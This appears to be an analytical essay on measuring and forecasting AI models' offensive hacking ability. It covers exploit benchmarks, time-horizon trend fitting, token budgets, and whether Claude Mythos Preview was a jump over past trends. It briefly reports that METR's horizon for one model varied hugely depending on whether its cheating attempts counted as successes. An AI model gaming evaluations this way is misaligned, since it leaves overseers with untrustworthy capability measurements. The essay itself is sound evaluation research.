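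ExploitBench, a test of exploit development from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how partial credit can mislead. It has 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and it gives credit for each stage towards a full exploit. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But working on its own at the budget tested, Kimi K3 did not produce a single full exploit that let it run code of its choice, which is the stage that matters most to an attacker. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. Someone who saw only the partial score could think Kimi K3 was about a third of the way to being dangerous.

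Partial credit is the better measure when a skilled person can take over where the model stops. The number of attempts matters too, because an attacker has to succeed only once. If a model completes 10% of its attacks, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. For attackers who can retry freely, the chance of a successful attack therefore rises earlier and less suddenly than the success rate of a single attempt. This may not hold against a defended network, because each failure gives the security team another chance to notice the attack.

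There is a limit to how large a jump the scoring can explain. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Suppose the older model's true success rate was 5% and the newer one's was 78%, about the lowest rate reasonably consistent with 12 successes in a row. If the attack were a chain of 32 equal steps, the failure rate per step would still have had to fall about twelvefold, from 8.9% to 0.8%. The reduction is nearly the same for any other long chain. If one hard step caused most of the failures instead, the newer model must have become far better at that step. Smoother scoring would shrink this jump, but a large improvement would remain unless GPT-5.6 Sol failed mainly because it ran out of time or tokens.

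Zero Energy is also hard to score in any other way. AISI built The Last Ones around a planned route, so progress can be scored by counting the steps completed. It built no set route into Zero Energy, so models could take different paths, and there is no obvious equivalent of step 22. Partial progress may become harder to measure as ranges become more realistic, which is when forecasters most need to measure it.

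Where models are scored on both complete attacks and separate steps, the complete-attack score shows how dangerous a model is now, and progress on the separate steps gives some warning of when complete attacks will become common.

### How a test can hide a jump

A metric can also hide a real jump, most simply by saturating. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's shorter test suite on every attempt, even with a low token cap, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of the six. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon, and a model twice as good would have received the same score.

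Time and cost can continue to measure progress after a success rate reaches its ceiling. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run they completed, so their success rates were the same. But Constantin reports that the median time for a complete attack fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost from $429 to $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A security team that needs a day to respond to an intruder would have had time to stop a typical attack by the older model but not by the newer one.

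Averaging can hide a jump even when the test isn't saturated. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, only eight of which were at expert level. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later. If a single model had made that whole advance and nothing else had changed, the average over all 70 tasks would have risen by only about eight percentage points, which could easily pass for ordinary progress.

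### Choosing the metric in advance

Anyone who picks a metric after seeing a new model's results can nearly always find one that shows a jump and one that doesn't. Forecasters should therefore write down their choice of metric beforehand and base it on the decision the forecast will inform. A company deciding whether its network could withstand an AI attack carried out without human help needs to know the rate of complete attacks, along with their time and cost. A government trying to predict when such attacks will become common should also track performance on the hardest individual steps. It makes sense to choose several metrics and report all of them, including those that show no jump.

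The test needs room for results well above or below the forecast. If the best existing model already succeeds 90% of the time, even a far more capable successor can't score much higher. If it scores zero, a forecaster can't tell how close it is to succeeding. It would help to test easier and harder versions of the same task and report the results for each level of difficulty separately.

Budgets have to be the same too, and equal numbers of tokens don't always mean equal budgets. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with $85 could have paid for about 70 attempts with the cheaper model. As AISI points out, a single score also hides how much computing the tester allowed, which is another reason to test at several budgets. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate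 what AI agents* reports that about 8% of cyber tasks in AISI's wider tests were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens.

The software around the model can matter even more. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 fifteenth out of 18 models on attack ability, but with better software for using tools and staying on task, the same model rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that this closed a 67-point gap. Testers therefore have to give the old and new models the same software to find out whether the new model is a jump. They should use the best software available if they want to measure what attackers can do today, although some of the change won't come from the model.

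Forecasters also need to agree on the scoring rules, including those for cheating. METR (2026) put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. That difference is too large for anyone to judge how many months ahead of trend a model is without first agreeing on the rules.

Finally, the forecaster should decide how many runs to make and how large a departure from the trend will count as a jump. Ten runs per model are too few for most comparisons of success rates. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% at the usual standard of statistical significance, testers would need about 40 runs of each model. At $85 a run, that is $3,400 per model, a small expense beside the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy.

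## How fast AI hacking ability has been growing

By early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that the best AI models could complete was doubling about every five months, and the models that came out that spring were well above the trend. Progress doesn't seem to have slowed since. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and in December saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

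The Zero Energy results from that month don't extend the trend directly, because they are success rates, costs and the models' own run times, while a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. The run times can't be substituted for human times because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't help extend the trend either, because it varies so much with how METR scores cheating.

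### From test results to a trend line

To calculate a time horizon, testers first find out how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. The model then attempts the same tasks, six times each in METR's tests.

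Next, the testers fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the chance of success is one half, and $a$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. It normally compares a student's ability with a question's difficulty, and METR used human time as the difficulty.

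Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths:

| Human time | Successes out of ten |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 |
| 1 hour | 5 |
| 4 hours | 2 |

A curve with $h$ at 60 minutes and $a$ at 0.69 passes exactly through all three results. On this curve, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results don't line up this well, so a computer finds the values of $h$ and $a$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

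If the model had succeeded at three of the four-hour tasks instead of two, the best-fitting curve would be flatter. The 50% horizon would rise to 73 minutes, but the 80% horizon would fall to 13 minutes, even though the model had done better on the test. These figures can therefore depend heavily on a few results at one end of the range.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and draw a straight line through them. Suppose three record-setting models come out six months apart, with horizons of 15, 40 and 60 minutes. On the best-fitting line, the horizon doubles twice in those twelve months, so the doubling time is six months. Six months after the third model, the line reaches 132 minutes. A model released then with a horizon of 264 minutes (4.4 hours) would be one doubling above the line, or six months ahead of trend.

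METR found that an exponential curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. It also considered an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, but growth had shown no sign of slowing, so tiny differences in the data would have led to very different estimates of the ceiling.

A model's time horizon is only a rough guide to the tasks it can do. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model. METR also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would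 be faster.

### Three estimates for hacking

Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to hacking in a self-funded study in July 2025. He used 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from terminal commands that an expert types in about a second to a CTF task that took the fastest team in the original competition 25 hours. Peters found that the horizon was doubling about every five months and that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

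The trend comes from seven models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, with a gap of more than two years in the middle. Peters had wanted to include GPT-4 and early Claude and Gemini models, but they were no longer publicly available. Each model attempted each task only once.

The line accounted for 94% of the variation in the horizons, but the horizon doubled so many times over five and a half years that even a large miss hardly affects this percentage. If Peters calculated it on a logarithmic scale, the typical model was about 1.3 doublings away from the line, or between six and seven months of progress. A new model half a year ahead of that trend would not have been unusual.

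Peters listed several other weaknesses and planned a larger study with Jack Payne to fix them. All the longer tasks had been CTFs, so the new study would add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use vulnerabilities from real software. It would also run each model several times and pay a security professional to estimate the human times. Grants for this work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

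Lyptus published the study in 2026, and Jack Clark quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models from 2024 onwards. The newest frontier models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. The study used seven benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times. GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the closed models. AISI later found a gap of four to seven months for newer models.

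AISI uses its own suite of short tasks, which had grown to 96 by July 2026, and focuses on 80% reliability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described performance in some areas as doubling every eight months. Models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years' experience in security. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, based only on the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

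| Series | Human times | Limit on each attempt | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Mostly estimates made with AI help | 15 or 25 tool uses on CTFs | 6 minutes at 50% | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours at 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Timed for over a third of tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80%, for Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

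The horizons in the table aren't directly comparable. On the curve in the example above, a model with a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 is also several months older than Opus 4.6, and AISI doesn't count it among the best models at hacking. After accounting for these differences, Lyptus's and AISI's results may not differ much.

METR's results give some outside support. AISI calculated from them that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. This support isn't fully independent, because the two series include some of the same models and METR's suite contains some cyber tasks.

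### Why six minutes became three hours

Most of the gap between the first two studies' results must come from differences in how they measured. Together, they put the best horizon at six minutes in June 2025 and 3.2 hours in February 2026, which would mean five doublings in eight months. Neither study found growth nearly that fast. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, six minutes would have grown to about 16 minutes over the same period.

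The human times are the most likely reason that *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* reported horizons so far below the hour or so that METR had found for software. For the hardest set of tasks, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one in competition, and then used those times as reference points when estimating other CTFs. A reader objected that the fastest team's time doesn't show how long a typical expert would take. Peters agreed, and thought this could explain much of the gap. If a typical expert needs five times as long as the fastest team, correcting the times makes every horizon on those tasks five times longer, even though the models haven't improved.

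An error like that doesn't affect the trend if it is the same for every task, because multiplying all the horizons by five leaves the doubling time unchanged. If the error grows with the length of the task, however, the measured doubling time will be wrong. Suppose testers are right about one-minute tasks but estimate one hour for tasks that really take three, with the error growing steadily in between. Correcting the times would then cut a doubling time of 5.7 months to 4.5. Long tasks are the hardest to time, and even AISI has only a few human attempts at its six longest.

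The two studies disagree even more about old models. Extending Peters's five-month doubling time backwards from June 2025 gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task in the study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus gave the same model 30 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long. A very low starting point makes later growth look fast, which is why Peters got a doubling time of 5 months and Lyptus got 9.8 for nearly the same period. The apparent agreement between Peters's 5 months and Lyptus's other figure, 5.7, is partly luck, since the 5.7 leaves out everything before 2024.

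### How far back the trend goes

The choice of starting date for the trend changes forecasts by more than a year. A horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, is 3.6 doublings above Lyptus's 3.2 hours. Reaching it would take about three years at 9.8 months per doubling, 21 months at 5.7, and 17 months at AISI's 4.7.

AISI had a good reason to start its trend in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, although choosing a starting date after seeing the data can make almost any trend look as if it has sped up. Three sets of results now give doubling times of four to six months for the recent period, and that range is probably the best basis for judging a model from spring 2026. At that pace, a model two doublings above the trend would be eight to twelve months ahead. At Lyptus's longer-run rate, it would be nearly twenty months ahead.

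The choice of models seems to matter less, since leaving out any one of them barely changes AISI's estimate. But all the models were assessed using the same tasks and the same human completion times, so leaving one out would not reveal an error in those. Between November 2025 and February 2026, new results and a new analysis evidently changed the estimate much more than removing any single model would.

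Chance also affects which models count as the best. In Peters's study, the small model o4-mini had a slightly longer horizon than OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters checked the logs, found no scoring errors, and attributed the result to chance. It didn't affect the trend because o4-mini wasn't on the list of state-of-the-art models.

Over a few months, scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster than any of these trends suggest. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 40% on CVE-Bench and 27% on OpenAI's own CTFs. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 80% and 76%. On the example curve, three months of growth at AISI's rate would raise a score of 40% to only about 51%. Part of the difference may come from the test set-up, and a small gain in ability can change a score near the middle of the scale a lot. But even before Mythos Preview, progress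 between releases was less regular than the fitted lines suggest.

### What a bigger token budget is worth

When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from 2 million to 10 million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon would take about ten months to grow that much. An analyst who compared a new model at the larger budget with an old one at the smaller budget could therefore mistake the effect of the extra tokens for about ten months of progress.

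Some of that gain may come from retrying tasks rather than from the extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a brief summary of the study, describes rerunning the tasks that the model had failed with the larger budget. A model that retries its failures will succeed at some by luck. If the two attempts were independent, the retry alone would raise the horizon on the example curve from 3.1 hours to about 7.5. The real effect is probably much smaller, because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. A fairer comparison would rerun every task at both budgets.

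Keeping the budget fixed, as AISI does, removes this problem, but a low cap holds back recent models more than older ones. AISI says this is because recent models benefit more from extra tokens. The trend at 2.5 million tokens is therefore probably slower than the trend in what models can do when an attacker pays for more. Lyptus's researchers similarly thought their own test still underestimated the rate of progress.

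If newer models need more tokens to perform at their best, a fixed token cap will hide part of any sudden improvement. Correcting for this requires running both the newest model and the earlier ones at a larger budget, and as Peters found, some of the earlier models may no longer be available.

### Why the latest horizons have almost no upper limit

Testers estimate a model's horizon by finding the task length at which its success rate drops to 50% or 80%. This requires tasks on both sides of that point, so they can't locate it if the model succeeds at nearly everything.

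That is what happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's six longest tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. To see how little a perfect score says about the upper end, take the example curve and suppose a model attempts six eight-hour tasks once each:

| Model's real 80% horizon | Chance of completing all six |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2% |
| 4 hours | 9% |
| 20 hours | 56% |
| 200 hours | 94% |
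| 2,000 hours | 99% |

A perfect score is good evidence that the horizon isn't two hours, but it barely helps distinguish 20 hours from 2,000. A program that calculates the most likely horizon would keep raising its estimate forever, because each increase makes the perfect score slightly more likely. In practice, failures on shorter tasks usually limit the estimate, but only weakly.

AISI's error bars show the same problem. AISI estimates the uncertainty by randomly drawing a new set of tasks and runs from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the horizon, 1,000 times over. Each draw has about a 37% chance of leaving out any particular task. GPT-5.5 fell short on only one of the six longest tasks, so more than a third of its draws probably contain no failure on a long task, and the horizon from those draws can be enormous.

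The estimate also depends on how steeply a model's success rate falls on tasks longer than the longest one tested. AISI can't determine this for the newest models because its tasks aren't long enough. METR has the same problem with its software tasks, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added that warning in May 2026, on the day it published a result for an early version of Mythos Preview.

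The data on the spring 2026 models support a minimum lead over the trend much better than a maximum. An analyst who quotes the middle of the error bar as the size of the jump is relying mostly on the shape of the assumed curve.

Longer tasks would fix this, but testers would have to time experts doing them. Six 100-hour tasks with three experts on each would take 1,800 hours of skilled work, about a year for one person. At AISI's doubling time, the horizon would grow almost sixfold in that year, so testers would need to plan the next set of tasks before finishing the first. The alternative is a measure that doesn't need human times, such as Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score per model.

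## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before other models caught up. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model was a leap forward in both vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Over the next two months, analysts estimated that the model was between about three weeks and about seven months ahead of past trends on cyber tasks.

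### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's clearest evidence came from the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had found a set of vulnerabilities in one part of Firefox 147, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed them in the next version. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned these vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 attempts.

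As with AISI's 32-step range, counting only complete successes exaggerates the change in skill. Suppose each model made 500 attempts and each exploit took ten equally hard steps. The overall success rate would have risen from 0.4% to 36%, but the success rate at each step only from 58% to 90%. The failure rate per step would still have fallen by about three quarters, which is a large improvement for two months.

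The researchers also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little more than twice as many, and a handful at the next two. It also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

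Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and that the model's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, hacking ability can jump as a by-product of other work, and a forecaster can't rule out a jump just because a company spends little on teaching its models to hack.

Neither experiment shows how many months ahead of the trend the new model was, because each compares it only with its immediate predecessors. Opus 4.6 was so close to zero on Firefox exploits that nobody could have drawn a useful trend line for them before April.

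### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's estimate, from June 2026, uses the Cyber-ECI. The method is a modified version of the one behind its general index, which gives each model $m$ an ability $c_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$ and a steepness $a_b$. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(c_m - d_b)}}.$$

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same tests, as long as their sets of tests overlap enough to link them.

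An index like this can show differences between models that are hard to see on an easy test. Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 2, and the steepness is 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of −3, they score 95% and 99%, a gap so small that a few faulty questions could erase it. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2, they score 12% and 50%.

Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Six of them show how much the tasks differ:

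| Benchmark | Material | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past vulnerabilities | Crashing the program through the vulnerability described |
| ExploitBench | 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's engine for web programs | Partial credit for up to 16 capabilities, full credit for running code of the model's choice |
| ExploitGym | 898 vulnerabilities in Chrome's engine, Linux and other programs | Running code of the model's choice |
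| SCONE-Bench | 405 programs for handling cryptocurrency that thieves had exploited | Finding and exploiting a weakness in at least one of eight tries |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attack scenarios | Completing the whole attack |
| CTI-REALM | Reports about real threats | Writing rules that detect the attack |

Some of these benchmarks have a ceiling below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum. Epoch AI reports similar results with any ceiling of 50% or more.

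On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's cyber ranges.

Several of these benchmarks use old vulnerabilities, so a model may have seen the solutions in its training data. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason they turned to vulnerabilities nobody had found before. Memorised solutions could have inflated the seven-month figure. They are less likely to have affected the Firefox experiment, because Opus 4.6 had found those vulnerabilities only recently.

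### Point Estimate's pooled benchmarks

About a month earlier, Point Estimate had found a lead of only 0.75 months. For each public cyber benchmark with enough data, it converted percentage scores to a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, then fitted a trend to the best earlier scores. It measured how far ahead of each trend Mythos Preview was and took the median lead across benchmarks. It repeated the calculation many times on random redraws of the data.

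The 90th percentile of the results was only 2.6 months. GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months, with a 90th percentile of 4.8 months. Point Estimate called the pooling a sanity check rather than a formal analysis and warned that the figures were very rough.

This range for Mythos Preview lies entirely below Epoch AI's, which starts at three months. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, and the two analyses must differ in their data or methods.

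### Why the cyber estimates differ

The analysts were partly measuring different models. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one, which it gave to its partners on 7 April. Epoch AI found the early version very close to GPT-5.5. Microsoft's CTI-REALM result was for the early version. AISI's first results probably were too, because the model it tested could not complete its Cooling Tower range, and Epoch AI says the stronger version did. Point Estimate relied on both Microsoft and AISI.

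The analysts also disagreed about which tests still had room for improvement. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, which was almost exactly on trend. Point Estimate considered this the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects the benchmark is essentially saturated, because its instructions don't make clear that a model must use the particular vulnerability described. When any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. If unclear instructions explain most of the remaining failures, even a far better model could not have scored much above 83%.

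CyberGym also requires only causing a crash, the part of exploit development where Anthropic's tests showed the least improvement. CTI-REALM, where Mythos Preview was on trend as well, tests defence. Both results are compatible with a large jump in the ability to write full exploits.

Taking the median across benchmarks would hide a jump of this kind. Suppose a model is −1, 0, 0.75, 2 and 8 months ahead on five benchmarks. The median is 0.75 months, and it would stay the same if the largest lead were 80 months. Using the median protects against one faulty benchmark, but it also discards evidence of a real jump in one skill. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to large differences on difficult tests, which makes it better at detecting such a jump but more vulnerable to a flaw in one of those tests.

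The choice of release date can change a model's estimated lead over the trend by months. Point Estimate dated every other model from the day the public could use it, but had to date Mythos Preview from its announcement. Counting from a public release two months later would cut a seven-month lead to five, and would put a model with a 0.75-month lead behind the trend. The announcement date is more useful for estimating what AI can do, but the date of public access is more relevant to when an ordinary criminal could have bought the ability.

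Both analyses mostly compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 at similar numbers of tokens, but GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token. According to Point Estimate, GPT-5.5 might have done substantially better than Mythos Preview at equal cost. If so, Mythos Preview was a larger jump in the best achievable result than in what an attacker could achieve on a fixed budget.

Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing for exploit development because it covers the stronger version and includes tests that could still show a difference. The Firefox results also support a clear jump. The seven-month figure is uncertain, though, and a lead of three or four months would fit the evidence nearly as well.

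### General ability at one company

Anthropic also reported a jump in general ability. It calculated its own version of Epoch AI's general index, using a different mix of public and internal benchmarks. Anthropic's earlier models lay close to a straight line on this index. According to Point Estimate, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of that line.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the slopes Anthropic fitted. If the break in the trend comes at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Two months at that pace equal 8.6 months at the old one, which puts Mythos Preview 6.6 months ahead of the old trend. If the break comes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the pace rose by a factor of 1.86. The 4.28 figure depends heavily on the single result for Mythos Preview. The article also estimates from Anthropic's chart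 that the score rose by about eight points, or roughly six months of progress at the old pace, which would make the lead about four months.

This index includes only Anthropic's models, so a jump on it could be an advance for the whole industry or just Anthropic catching up. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, for example, Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, far above Anthropic's previous models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95% in March. When Point Estimate calculated an approximate score for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's own index, it was only one to two months ahead of the best models from all companies.

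Most of the general jump therefore seems to have been specific to Anthropic. A defender preparing for the strongest model available should use the industry-wide figure, but a forecaster predicting Anthropic's next release has good reason to check the company's own series too.

The cause of the improvement is only partly known. Anthropic attributed it to research its staff did without much help from AI, but did not publish the details. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that the company may also have increased computing power faster than it had before, since leaked information described Mythos Preview as part of a new class of models larger than Opus. Its high price per token fits that explanation. If size was the main cause, part of the lead would have been a one-time gain from moving to a larger, more expensive class of model.

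### Vulnerability discovery and Project Glasswing

A sharp rise in recorded vulnerabilities may be evidence of a jump in AI's ability to find them. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded in the standard public list. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. These figures probably understate the increase in discoveries, because a newly found vulnerability can take weeks to appear in the list.

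But the organisations were also searching much more. Project Glasswing offered its members up to $100 million in credits for running Anthropic's models. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs over the code of the operating system OpenBSD and got several dozen findings. At that price, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 such searches. OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar programme, added more searching. The May figure is about 3.6 times the 2025 average, so four times as much searching could explain it without any improvement in the models, provided the extra searches were as productive as the old ones.

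Firefox's security fixes provide a rough way to separate the effect of the model from that of the search effort. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin notes that fixes rose from 25 in January to about 65 a month in February and March, when Opus 4.6 was searching the code with specialised software, and then to 423 in April. In April, the same kind of system with Mythos Preview accounted for most of 271 fixes. Wiblin concludes that the search software and the new model both made a large difference. This is plausible, but Mozilla may also have spent more on searching in April, and some vulnerabilities may have been fixed the month after they were found.

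By contrast, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and several AI tools had already searched it. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was noticeably better at finding problems than those earlier tools.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. That may be right, but curl, like a saturated benchmark, is a poor test of how much better the new model was. If curl's developers had already fixed nearly everything earlier tools could find, and few deeper flaws existed, even a far better model would have found almost nothing.

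The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's hacking ability. That also suggests the ability was not entirely new. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large program, depending on how much code the model has to search.

A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same code and budget. Anthropic's test on open-source projects came closest. Each model had one run per entry point, and Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many simple crashes. On a related test that Anthropic published in June, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, a newer model from the cheaper class. Both results suggest a real improvement at finding bugs, though a much smaller one than at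 writing exploits.

Mythos Preview may have improved the search in other ways. It was better at judging how serious a vulnerability was, and it could often write an exploit to prove it was real. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. A drop in false alarms would not show up in an index of success rates, but it saves human experts time, so a company can fix more vulnerabilities even if the model doesn't find any more.

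Later counts, like those from April and May, don't show how much any one model contributed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. The total shows how quickly AI is changing defenders' work, but by then several companies had strong models and many more people were searching for vulnerabilities.

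### A small jump by historical standards

Mythos Preview came nowhere near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, since even the top of Epoch AI's interval is only 13 months.

The lead looks much larger when counted in doublings. At The Decoder's reported doubling time of 5.7 months, seven months of progress is a 2.3-fold increase, between the leaps made by the George Washington Bridge and the superconductor YBCO. In July, AISI described the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it had seen since it began testing.

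However, Mythos Preview's lead was only about half as long as the 15-month Cyber-ECI trend before it. In all ten of AI Impacts' large robust jumps, the lead was longer relative to the preceding trend. GPT-5.5 was also above the trend line within weeks, so part of Mythos Preview's lead may have come from a speedup that other companies shared.

"Robust" is still a reasonable label for the jump in exploit development, because Epoch AI's interval is entirely above zero and the Firefox experiment also suggests a jump without relying on the same benchmarks. The label doesn't fit the advance in discovery, because nobody had a good trend to compare it with.

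### An isolated jump or a faster pace?

If Mythos Preview was an isolated jump of seven months, the old trend should have caught up with it in about November 2026. Until then, the best models should have been only slightly better than Mythos Preview. If the pace had increased instead, later models should have been much better than it before November.

The first few months looked more like an isolated jump. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it returned to the earlier trend in the company's general index, though this was weak evidence because Opus 4.7 belonged to the cheaper class. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. CAISI's July results for the best US models on The Last Ones were also little better than those of the April version of Mythos Preview.

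CyScenarioBench provides a useful series of scores because Irregular, which created it, told Epoch AI that results from different companies are comparable:

| Model | Release | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

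Scores barely rose between April and July, and then GPT-6 Astra reached twice Mythos Preview's success rate. On the example curve for time horizons, where the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, this increase corresponds to about 1.8 doublings of the time horizon in five months. AISI's trend from before Mythos Preview would have given 1.1 doublings over the same period. If the assumed curve is roughly right, progress after April was faster than the old trend, even measured from Mythos Preview's high starting point.

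Other tests also show a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's suite of challenges using real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, so Irregular's difficulty ratings may not match what is hard for a model. Nobody had planted vulnerabilities in these systems, so memorised solutions are a less likely explanation for the improvement.

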